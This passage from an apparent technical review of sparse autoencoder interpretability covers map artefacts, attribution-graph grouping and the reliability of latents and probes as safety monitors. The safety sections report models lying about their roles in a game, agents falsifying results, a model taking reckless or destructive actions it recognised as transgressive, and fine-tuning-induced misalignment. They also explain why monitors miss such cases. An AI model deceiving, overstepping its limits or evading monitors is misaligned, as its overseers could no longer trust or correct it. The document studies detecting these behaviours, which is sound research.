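With five dimensions, raising the minimum size from 7 to 9 cut the number of clusters from 579 to 2, and raising it again to 11 increased the number to 236. Even the eight clusters found without UMAP were mostly spurious, since one contained 33,063 inputs and the other seven had between 5 and 14 each. Tuononen and colleagues concluded that the layer had no strong clusters. Its activity varied continuously with signal quality, and they suspect that UMAP split this continuum into separate clusters.

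Two-dimensional UMAP pictures, coloured by signal quality, had shown the continuum quite well. The trouble came from clustering UMAP's output. The study followed published advice to keep at least four dimensions when clustering after UMAP, whereas Freeman and colleagues kept only two.

These clusters contain inputs rather than latents, so the counts don't transfer directly to an SAE. Real groups can be hard to detect from distances in many dimensions, so a higher count after UMAP doesn't prove an error. But latents that cover successive arcs of a circle also form a continuum, and UMAP could split it into separate clusters that look like distinct features.

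### Checking a map

An analyst who sees islands on the map should cluster the latents in the original space and colour the map by those clusters. If the colours match the islands, the grouping doesn't depend on the layout. Colouring the map by clusters found on the map itself would make almost any picture look convincing. The average cosine within and between the original-space clusters measures how strong the grouping is, which the map can't show.

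Coda and colleagues' method clusters the data first, draws each cluster separately, and then arranges the drawings using only shifts, rotations and reflections. A single setting controls how much extra space separates the clusters, so the analyst can report the exaggeration.

Running t-SNE or UMAP with several seeds and several values of perplexity or n_neighbors will show which islands depend on one run. The analyst should record which latents stay together across runs, since their positions will change anyway. Islands that appear in every run may still be exaggerated, because the theorem of Bergam and colleagues covers every perplexity and every layout at which t-SNE can stop.

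Precision and recall measure how well the map preserves neighbours. Precision is the share of a latent's neighbours on the map that are also its neighbours in the original space, and recall is the share of its original neighbours that are also its neighbours on the map. If both neighbour lists contain ten latents, the two measures are always equal. A more useful version of precision is the share of the ten nearest latents on the map that are among the 50 nearest in the original space, which allows for the near misses that Lause and colleagues describe. The analyst should report these figures for individual latents as well as on average, because accuracy can vary widely across the map.

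Van der Hoorn and colleagues propose a check that uses the graph of neighbours that t-SNE or UMAP builds, instead of the layout. They first label each point with the group it should belong to. Their version of precision is the share of a point's link weight that goes to points with the same label, and their version of recall is based on how many points with that label it links to. If the graph doesn't connect the members of a group, the layout can't be expected to show them together, but if the graph connects them well and the map still splits them, the layout caused the split. Running the same test on an analyst's clusters would help identify a continuum that the layout has split.

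An analyst can judge the islands in a map by comparing it with a map of shuffled data. For a map of decoder directions, the analyst can shuffle each coordinate separately across the latents, which keeps the range of values but breaks up the families. If the shuffled map has similar islands, those in the real map are little evidence of families. The comparison can be fairer if a colleague makes it without knowing which map is real.

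The analyst can also count how often each latent appears among the nearest neighbours of others, then redraw the map without the most frequent ones. If new islands appear, a hub may have been hiding them. Adding a new dictionary's latents to an existing UMAP is not a reliable way to compare it with the old one, because the new points can take on the shape of the old data. This happened when Chari and Pachter placed uniformly scattered points on a UMAP fitted to cells.

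## Does grouping change the account of how a model reaches an answer?

Grouping can change how many steps the account has and which routes to the answer can be distinguished, but a strong intermediate step often remains. The best-studied example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Researchers have used different units and grouping methods to trace how several models reach "Austin", and most found a separate step for Texas.

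### Attribution graphs and supernodes

An attribution graph is a diagram of the computation behind one output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs with a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but is trained to predict the output of a layer's neurons from their input. Its latents therefore represent steps in a computation, unlike an SAE's latents, which represent parts of an activation.

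The nodes of the graph are the active latents, the tokens of the prompt, the likely next tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The arrow from latent *s* to node *t* has the weight

A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

where aₛ is the activation of *s*, and *w* is how much one unit of that activation adds to the input of *t*. Ameisen and colleagues hold the model's attention fixed, which makes these effects add up. They then prune the graph, typically removing about 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. That can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

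Researchers merge nodes into supernodes to make the graph readable. In one example, a model had to write an acronym for a name containing the word "Digital", and three latents fired on that word, each responding more strongly to a different capitalisation or context. Ameisen and colleagues merged the three into one supernode because only the initial D mattered for the acronym and all three had positive arrows to the same later nodes.

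Feature splitting is another reason to merge latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve. The latents also became less general as the dictionary grew. With a large dictionary, a step such as "say 'during'" may exist only as a group of latents.

A supernode is specific to a prompt and a question. Ameisen and colleagues grouped latents by the contexts they fire in, their effects on the output or their connections, depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate. Their "Michael Jordan" group included a latent that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". They tried clustering by decoder direction and by connections, but no automated method produced all the groups they needed.

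### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their graph, a "Dallas" group activates a "Texas" group, which combines with groups for "capital" to promote "Austin". The model also uses a shortcut to the answer alongside this two-step route.

Lindsey and colleagues chose the groups and labels before testing them. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas group weakened, the "say a capital" group barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas group and activated California latents found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, though Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter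 of the prompts they try.

### How ADAG groups nodes

Annotating a graph by hand can take one to two hours. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the work by describing each node with two lists of numbers. The input attribution lists how much of the node's activation comes from each token in the prompt, and the output contribution lists how much the node raises or lowers the score of each likely next token. Two nodes are similar if both lists are similar. If *a* is the cosine similarity of the input lists and *b* that of the output lists, with negative values set to zero, the similarity is their harmonic mean:

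s = 2ab / (a + b)

A harmonic mean is low whenever either value is low. For *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, it is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5. If two nodes respond to the same tokens but push the output in opposite directions, *b* is zero and so is *s*. ADAG averages *s* over the prompts where both nodes appear, then applies spectral clustering. The researcher picks the number of groups.

Arora and colleagues tested this on neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using questions about state capitals. The table gives the share of pairs within a group that have opposing effects on every likely next token, and the silhouette score. The second and third rows each change one part of ADAG. The last two methods cluster the lists directly. Ward clustering is a form of hierarchical clustering that keeps the spread within each cluster small.

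| Method | Opposing pairs, 16 groups | Opposing pairs, 64 groups | Silhouette, 16 groups | Silhouette, 64 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| ADAG with an ordinary average, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| ADAG without normalising for how connected each node is | 1.3% | 11.7% | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| k-means | 14.4% | 10.3% | −0.06 | 0.02 |
| Ward | 14.6% | 12.4% | −0.08 | −0.05 |

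ADAG almost eliminates opposing pairs, but at 16 groups the ordinary average does nearly as well, so the harmonic mean explains little of the improvement there. Group size may explain more. ADAG's groups were much more even in size than those from k-means and Ward clustering. The reported variation in group sizes implies that those two methods each put more than half of the neurons into a single group, which would naturally contain many neurons with opposing effects.

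The silhouette scores are low for every method. A score of 0.07 means that a typical neuron is hardly closer to its own group than to the nearest other group, so many of the boundaries are nearly arbitrary. Groups without opposing pairs are safer to use as units, but they aren't necessarily natural groups.

### Why opposing members mislead

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas". One raises the score of "Austin" by 3 and the other lowers it by 2. If an analyst puts them in one group, switching the group off lowers the score by only 1, and doubling its activation raises the score by only 1. The group therefore looks less important than either neuron alone.

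Averaging causes the same problem for labels. In ADAG, a language model labels each group from the average of its members' lists. The two neurons average to +0.5 for "Austin", so the labelling model would receive a list showing that the group weakly promotes the right answer, with no sign of any opposition.

Grouping neurons that promote an answer separately from those that suppress it can reveal steps that work against the answer. On the Dallas prompt, one of ADAG's groups had the label "not[southern capitals]", and switching it off raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%. If its neurons had been grouped with ones that promote "Austin", their effects would have partly cancelled out.

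The measure of opposing pairs is lenient, however. It counts a pair only if the two neurons have opposite effects on every likely next token, so a group can pass even if its members affect "Texas" in the same direction and "Austin" in opposite directions.

### Letting a language model form the groups

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a simpler method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They have GPT-5 mini describe each latent from five text examples and the tokens it promotes or suppresses, then sort the descriptions into groups. They let GPT-5 mini leave a latent ungrouped, and instruct it to separate latents that represent a concept from latents that promote saying it.

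The results were compared with 15 human-annotated graphs of Gemma 2 2B. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick the group's member from ten latent descriptions. In the other, it had to pick the five out of ten text excerpts that activate the group's latents.

| Grouping | Picking the latent | Picking the excerpts | Latents per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
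| GPT-5 mini, 100 most influential latents | 83.1% | 82.1% | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, all latents | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |

The first test favours GPT-5 mini because the model formed its groups from the same descriptions that the test uses. People may have grouped latents for reasons that the descriptions don't mention, such as their connections. On the second test, which is fairer, GPT-5 mini and people do about equally well.

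Patel and colleagues then tried 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about other countries. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97. In two of the other three, it missed latents that were there, and in the third, the pruned graph had none. GPT-5 mini could see the prompt and the model's top three predictions, so it might have guessed which step to look for. But suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling their activation raised it, effects that a good name alone would not produce.

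The method worked much less well for arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel routes, where some estimate the size of the sum and another computes its last digit. When they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, changing only the last digit.

Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition problems and got 1,885 groups. Only 12 had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most were named after a surface token, such as a digit or the plus sign, and most of the rest were about outputting a number. An analyst reading a graph of these groups would learn that the model reads digits and outputs digits. Gemma 2 2B may not add exactly as Claude does, but the labels would reveal little about any method of addition.

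These uninformative groups still scored 87% and 70% on the two tests, compared with 10% and 50% for guessing. A high score therefore means that a group is coherent, but the group may still hide the mechanism. The text examples may be part of the problem. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes mislabelled addition latents when they relied on such examples, and corrected the labels by plotting each latent's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

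### Neurons or latents as nodes

Using neurons as nodes removes the dependence on a dictionary's width and random seed, and leaves no reconstruction error. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neuron graphs were about as small as graphs built from SAE latents on sentences where Llama 3.1 8B has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. This answers the usual objection that a graph would need too many neurons because neurons are polysemantic. When they kept the most important neurons and set the others to their average activations, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb.

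Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did substantially worse than transcoder latents on their measures, including interpretability. But their neuron baseline removed every neuron below an activation threshold. Arora and colleagues argue that a fairer comparison would apply the same tracing method to neurons and latents. The two groups also disagree about what to measure, since a small graph can still be hard to read.

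On the Dallas prompt, Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups matching those Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude. Changing the activity of five groups changed the model's top answer as expected. For example, suppressing the Texas group made it name other states' capitals. Changing the sixth group, "state", did not affect the top answer. These interventions are stronger evidence than the resemblance between the two graphs, which is weak by itself because the researchers knew the earlier result and left out more than 90% of the traced neurons.

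Patel and colleagues ran the same grouping pipeline on transcoder latents and on neurons. It placed 60.2% of the latents in a group but only 21.6% of the neurons. The neuron graphs had about 148 nodes each and the latent graphs about 45, so some of the difference may come from the neuron graphs including less influential nodes. On a prompt about Burlington, the latent graph had a group for Vermont and the neuron graph did not. Someone who saw only the neuron graph might conclude that the model gets from Burlington to Montpelier without using Vermont as an intermediate step.

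### What survives regrouping

The Texas step's effect on the answer is robust. It appears in Claude with latents and in Llama with neurons, and in Gemma 2 2B it persists when the size of the groups changes greatly. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) groups latents by how they respond to a few extra prompts about the same concepts. For the Dallas prompt, this gave eight groups containing 458 latents, while a human annotator had put 21 latents into five groups.

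To compare the two groupings, Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the other 49 states and tried to make the model answer "Austin" by suppressing the original state's groups and amplifying those from the Dallas graph. The automatic Dallas groups succeeded for 40 states, the human ones for 38, and random sets of latents for none. They searched for the best combination of groups and strength for each state, which somewhat inflates the success rates. Even so, two very different groupings support the same claim about what the model uses.

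The number of steps is less robust. A cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues prefer, lets one latent contribute to several layers, so it merges repeated steps before anyone groups the nodes. The path from prompt to answer averaged 2.3 steps with this design and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to latents in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but it leaves out a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthen one another, and that loop may be part of how the model works.

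Grouping can also make two different routes to an answer look the same. One of ADAG's 64 groups is labelled "Dallas Texas". Switching it off cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. If the group contains the neurons for both the city and the state, as its label suggests, the step from Dallas to Texas happens inside it. The graph would then show the same arrow from "Dallas Texas" to "Austin" whether the model had worked out the state or had simply memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

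## Can a safety monitor or audit rely on single latents?

A single latent can give an auditor a good lead, but it usually makes a poor monitor, and its failure to activate is weak evidence that a behavior is absent. In the main comparisons on harmful intent and deception, a linear probe did about as well as latents or better, however the researchers grouped them.

### Safety-relevant latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

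In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for lying, deception and power-seeking, including the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to stop cooperating. They also found some for sycophancy, bias, backdoors in code and dangerous content such as making bioweapons. They warned against reading too much into their existence, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. Any model trained on novels and court reports probably represents deception.

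The tests of individual latents in "Scaling Monosemanticity" also don't measure recall, or how often a latent fires when its concept is present, which a monitor needs. For a few examples, such as the Golden Gate Bridge latent, the paper checked that the concept was present when the latent fired, and that changing the latent changed the model's output as expected. For the first check, Claude 3 Opus rated how well the label fitted the text at roughly 1,000 activations, and the label consistently fitted when the activation was strong. But the latent had fired on every rated passage, so this check measures only precision.

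### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose an analyst has 1,000 unsafe passages and 100,000 harmless ones. In a narrow SAE, a broad latent for unsafe requests fires on 900 of the unsafe passages and 1,000 of the harmless ones. In a wide SAE, the matching latent fires on 600 unsafe passages and 500 harmless ones, because more specific latents have absorbed some of its content.

The analyst finds 15 of these children, for subjects such as poisons and stolen passwords, and flags a passage if the parent or any child fires. This rule catches 880 unsafe passages. Each child also fires on 0.1% of the harmless passages, so if no two latents fire on the same harmless passage, the total false-alarm rate is 0.5% + 15 × 0.1% = 2%.

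| Detector | Unsafe passages caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad latent, narrow SAE | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
| Broad latent, wide SAE | 600 | 500 | 55% |
| Broad latent and 15 children, wide SAE | 880 | 2,000 | 31% |

All three rows use the same model, so the drop from 900 to 600 isn't evidence that the model represents unsafe requests less clearly. The claim "some latent fires on most unsafe passages" is true at both widths, but "the unsafe latent catches 90%" is true at only one.

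Grouping recovers most of the lost recall but quadruples the false alarms. A fair comparison would set each detector's threshold so that all raise the same number of false alarms, then compare how many unsafe passages each catches. The 880 may also overstate the union's performance. If the analyst chose the children by looking at these same passages, the union could easily miss an unsafe request on a new subject.

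### Detecting harmful intent

That last worry proved justified in a 2025 experiment. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind built detectors for harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with new jailbreak wording. The test set also contained harmless tasks built around harmful text, such as a request to repeat it in capitals.

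Each detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A linear probe on the model's activations scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the shifted test. Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training prompts. A group of about 20 latents could fit them, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the shifted test. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

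Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful latents would be less likely than a probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. One possible explanation is that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. Another is that the SAE learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. Some evidence supports the second explanation. A probe trained on the original SAE's reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on the shifted test, so the reconstructions had lost information that mattered there.

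The latents did help expose problems in the training data. One of the best at separating the two classes seemed to fire on question marks, which revealed that only the harmless training data contained questions. The researchers cleaned up such differences before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe.

### A comparison on 113 tasks

SAEs might just handle harmful intent badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly unrelated to safety. For Gemma 2 9B, their main comparisons used SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. For each task, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

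Width mattered little, but a higher L0 and a larger group of latents both helped. This is compatible with the invented example. A fixed latent can lose much of its recall as the dictionary grows, but an analyst who picks a new group from each dictionary can find the latents that replaced it.

The researchers then tested whether adding SAE classifiers to a set of ordinary ones would help. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data. This was an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. The SAE classifiers also gave no consistent advantage when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

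The result depends on using a strong baseline. SAE classifiers that used each latent's maximum over all tokens beat probes that used only the last token on 19.6% of tasks. The figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also used all the tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* adds that the difference in baselines doesn't explain every disagreement between studies, since they also differ in how they select latents and which classifiers they train.

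A single latent sometimes does better than a probe or a group of latents. One latent from the SAE with 1 million latents, which seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, outperformed both a linear probe and a group of 128 latents on sentences that the dataset had apparently mislabelled. The researchers had fitted the probe and the group to the wrong labels, but they had used those labels only to pick the single latent, which already existed.

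A good score doesn't show what a latent detects. A latent for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 in English but 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. It didn't fire on the French phrase. Another latent scored 0.82 at separating AI-written from human text, apparently by firing on punctuation, because the AI texts in that dataset ended with a full stop more often.

An auditor who searches latents by label can also miss good detectors. The best latent for recognising places in Italy scored 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

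A group of latents can predict something without representing it. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) adapted an existing method that selects latents to predict a model's errors, and tested it on multiple-choice questions. The selected latents had an average AUROC of 0.775, but random latents reached 0.761. Without that control, the result would have looked like much stronger evidence than it is that the selected latents represent error.

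### Detecting deception

The difference between discussing deception and deceiving matters in practice. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put 38 models in a game where lying about their role was the easiest way to win, and all 38 lied at least once. The researchers examined latents from Google's Gemma Scope SAEs during such lies. Latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate in most cases, and only one, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably.

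DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with many latents at once. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared latent activations for prompts where it made the trade with those where it refused. The two groups looked clearly separate in heatmaps and t-SNE plots, but these can exaggerate separation. The most distinctive latents concerned securities regulation, trade execution code and quantity fields, so they may have detected trading rather than dishonesty. The researchers call their results preliminary, and some of their samples were very small.

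Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared the two kinds of input more carefully. They trained probes on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, once with Gemma 2 27B's activations and once with the latents of an SAE of width 131,072, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table gives the AUROC of the standard linear probe. The last two columns give an optimistic ceiling, from a probe trained and tested on the same kind of lie, after a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive.

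| Kind of lie | Activations | Latents | Ceiling, activations | Ceiling, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a false claim about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

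Switching from activations to latents changed the score by at most 0.05. The transferred probes scored 0.13 to 0.45 below the ceilings. Some of that gap may come from the follow-up question, but the choice of training examples probably matters far more here than the choice of unit. A score well below 0.5, as for hazardous knowledge, means the probe tended to rank the lies as more honest than the truthful answers.

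These results make a universal deception latent look unlikely. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites other recent work suggesting that models may represent different forms of deception differently, or along many directions at once. It suggests more flexible probes and richer training data as remedies.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many violations when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) fed recorded runs of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a linear probe on that model's activations to detect falsification. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%.

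Both false alarm rates are high for a long task. If false alarms were independent across turns, an honest 50-turn run would have a 64% chance of at least one at the 2% setting and a 39% chance at the 1% setting.

### Counting safety latents

The number of safety-related latents an auditor finds in a model reveals little on its own about how much the model represents about safety, because the count depends on the prompts, the SAE and the identification procedure. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) identified safety latents in published SAEs for Llama and found 54,390 with one pool of prompts and 30,861 with another. With an SAE adapted to safety text, the counts rose to 58,729 and 34,367. A different identification procedure gave 8,718 and 7,956.

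The membership changed too. On the first pool, 11,776 of the adapted SAE's safety latents were not in the original set. The total rose by only 4,339, so 7,437 of the original latents must have dropped out. The claim that the SAE has latents for jailbreak templates, for example, is much safer than any of these totals, because an analyst can check it by reading the passages that activate those latents.

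### Refusal and confabulation in a small model

Claims of absence need even more care than counts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examines what happens inside a model just before it refuses a factual question or confabulates, meaning that it confidently gives a wrong answer. On 784 questions, the small model Qwen3-1.7B gave 235 correct answers, 147 refusals and 402 wrong answers. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt distinguished upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers, with accuracy 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the best classifier based on the question alone.

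Kazei then looked for the same distinction in an SAE with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50. The refusal direction was spread over a set of latents rather than matching a single one. These latents were for tone and wording, including hedging, official language, polite phrasing, apology and the word "As", which opens most of this model's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff…").

The "As" latent fired before every refusal, but also before 49% of the wrong answers. If an analyst used it as an on/off detector on these two groups, only about 43% of its alarms would be refusals. A hedging latent separated the groups best, and the apology latent fired before 97% of refusals even though the model's refusals didn't use that latent's vocabulary. Which latent an analyst identifies as "the refusal latent" could therefore depend on the criterion.

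Kazei searched all 32,768 latents for a counterpart to confabulation and found none. The latents most associated with wrong answers concerned topics, phrasing and the format of an attempted answer. Kazei rightly limits the claim to one dictionary at one point in the model.

The SAE explained only half of the variance in these activations, so a marker could lie in the other half. It was trained on activations from the base version of Qwen, while Kazei studied the version trained to follow instructions, which may have acquired features absent from the SAE's training data. A confabulation feature may also be too rare for an SAE of this width to learn.

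The feature could also be part of latents that appear to represent something else. Suppose the model had a confabulation direction *q*, and the SAE learned latents along (t + q)/√2 for different topics *t*. A search for latents associated with wrong answers would then return a list of topics, as Kazei's search partly did. It would return much the same list if the model had no such direction but knew less about some topics than others. To tell these cases apart, an analyst could check whether the topic latents linked to wrong answers share a component that other topic latents lack.

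SAEs may very often lack latents for features that a model has. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features and found that they recovered only 9% of them. An analyst who took a missing latent as proof of a missing feature would have been wrong about the other 91%. Real models may differ, but anyone who claims that a feature is absent needs more evidence than a missing latent.

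Kazei's better evidence comes from probes, which don't depend on any dictionary. Probes trained to predict whether Qwen's answer would be correct beat the question-based classifiers by at most about 3 percentage points. This suggests that Qwen has at best a weak marker of its own errors that a linear probe can read at that position. On another set of questions, the margin was 4.4 points for Qwen but 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B, so it is probably false that small models in general have no such marker.

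### Latents in audits and system cards

An audit can tolerate a less reliable unit than a monitor can, because an auditor needs leads and can check each one by other means. The main risk comes from how the auditor picks the latents. DeLeeuw and colleagues picked theirs by label, which would miss any latent that carries deceptive content but is labeled as something else.

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, describe a broader approach. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used SAE latents alongside attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary, the SAE for Claude Mythos Preview covered a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic used gradients to find the latents that mattered most to the model's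 output. These latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

Selecting latents by their effect has an advantage over using a fixed list, because a gradient can pick out a specific latent that has absorbed the general deception content on one transcript. The auditor must still interpret that latent. A narrower SAE might well merge "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" into one latent, so an auditor who counted them as two independent warning signs could be counting one feature twice.

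Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) places its analyses of the model's internals in the part about how reliable the alignment assessment is, separately from its monitoring of the model in use. This seems a sensible use of such analyses. *Telling FIBS* describes production monitors that use activation probes, and cites a 2026 study in which access to a model's internals did not improve an automated auditing agent.

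Some conclusions in these cards are still ambitious. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it was aware these actions were transgressive. Active latents for wrongdoing would show that the model represented the idea of transgression at that moment. To support the claim of awareness, an auditor would also want to check whether the same latents stay inactive when the model takes similar but permitted actions, and whether other latents or a probe give the same result.

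## Do safety claims about causes hold when the dictionary or grouping changes?

Some of these claims hold, although few researchers have checked. The claim that latents for villainous or sarcastic characters can make a model misbehave has held up in several models, each with its own SAE. Claims that one particular latent is the main cause, or that a certain number of latents are responsible, mostly rest on a single dictionary.

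### Why an effect may not carry over

A researcher can intervene on a latent by adding a multiple of its decoder direction to the model's activations, or by switching the latent off wherever it fires. Feature splitting affects these two interventions differently. Suppose a latent for deceit in a narrow SAE splits into ten equally common and strong children in a wider one, and the children share its direction but fire in separate contexts. Adding any one child's direction everywhere has the same effect as adding the parent's, but switching off one child removes only about a tenth of the parent's effect. So a researcher who adds directions could report ten powerful causes of deceit, while one who switches off single latents in the same dictionary could report that no latent matters much.

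Siblings can also get their effect from a direction they only partly share. Let ten latents have the decoder directions

dᵢ = 0.6q + 0.8rᵢ

where *q* and all the rᵢ have length 1 and are at right angles. Any two of these latents have a cosine similarity of only 0.36. If *q* alone affects the behaviour, all ten will still pass a steering test, because adding any of them adds some *q*. An SAE trained with a different width or sparsity might give *q* its own latent, and the other ten might then have no effect. To check for this, a researcher can subtract the shared part and steer with what remains.

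Merging latents can also make their effects cancel, as happens when a group contains neurons for and against the same answer. Levinson points out that steering a latent that blends two concepts can produce the intended behaviour along with side effects in unrelated contexts. That is a reason to want more basic latents, but the tests of MetaSAEs covered labels and co-firing, not steering.

### OpenAI's persona latents

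Fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller dataset) to write insecure code or give bad advice can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for its cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o, using an SAE with 2.1 million latents trained on the model's middle layer.

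They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on 44 test prompts, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while making no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which fires on quotes from morally questionable characters and on role-play jailbreak prompts. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The other nine latents also worked in both directions. Steering towards the toxic persona improved the original model's predictions of the bad-advice training data, which may explain why fine-tuning strengthens this latent.

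The ten latents may not be ten separate causes. Six of them relate to sarcasm, at least loosely, and the ten decoder directions are more alike than those of random latents. A shared direction could therefore explain part of their effect. It probably can't explain all of it, because the latents produced different kinds of misbehaviour. The toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a satire latent did increase factual errors.

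Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested a single persona direction in Qwen2.5 models. Removing it from a model that had learned overtly harmful behaviour roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers, from 21%. Adding it to another model that shared only the first model's pretraining gave 2.83% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. One direction can therefore account for much, but not all, of the emergent misalignment in these models.

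The list of ten also depends on how the researchers searched. When Wang and colleagues ranked latents by their change in activation on the fine-tuning data instead of the test prompts, the toxic persona and the three main sarcasm latents stayed in the top 100, but two of the ten fell out of the top 1,000. Ranking by increases also leaves out any latent that matters because fine-tuning weakened it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most and tests whether reactivating them realigns the model. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) use attribution to choose latents instead.

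The toxic persona latent doesn't explain every misaligned answer. Some models fine-tuned on human-written data gave answers that were both incoherent and misaligned, and the latent was not very active in them.

### Persona latents in other models

Wang and colleagues used a single SAE at one layer, so their results don't show what they would have found in GPT-4o with a wider SAE or a different random seed. The closest evidence comes from other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched four open-weight models and found that misalignment training strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with single latents made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models nearly to their original rates of misaligned answers.

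SAEs for open models can be much narrower than OpenAI's. Arditi's *Finding Misaligned Persona Features in Open-Weight Models* provides one for Qwen2.5-7B with 131,072 latents, a sixteenth as many. But these comparisons change both the model and the SAE, so they can't isolate the effect of width. They support the claim that latents of this general kind influence emergent misalignment, but they don't show that another SAE trained on GPT-4o would contain the same ten. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents an SAE learns depend on its random seed, which is a reason to doubt that it would.

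### Blocking a fixed set of latents

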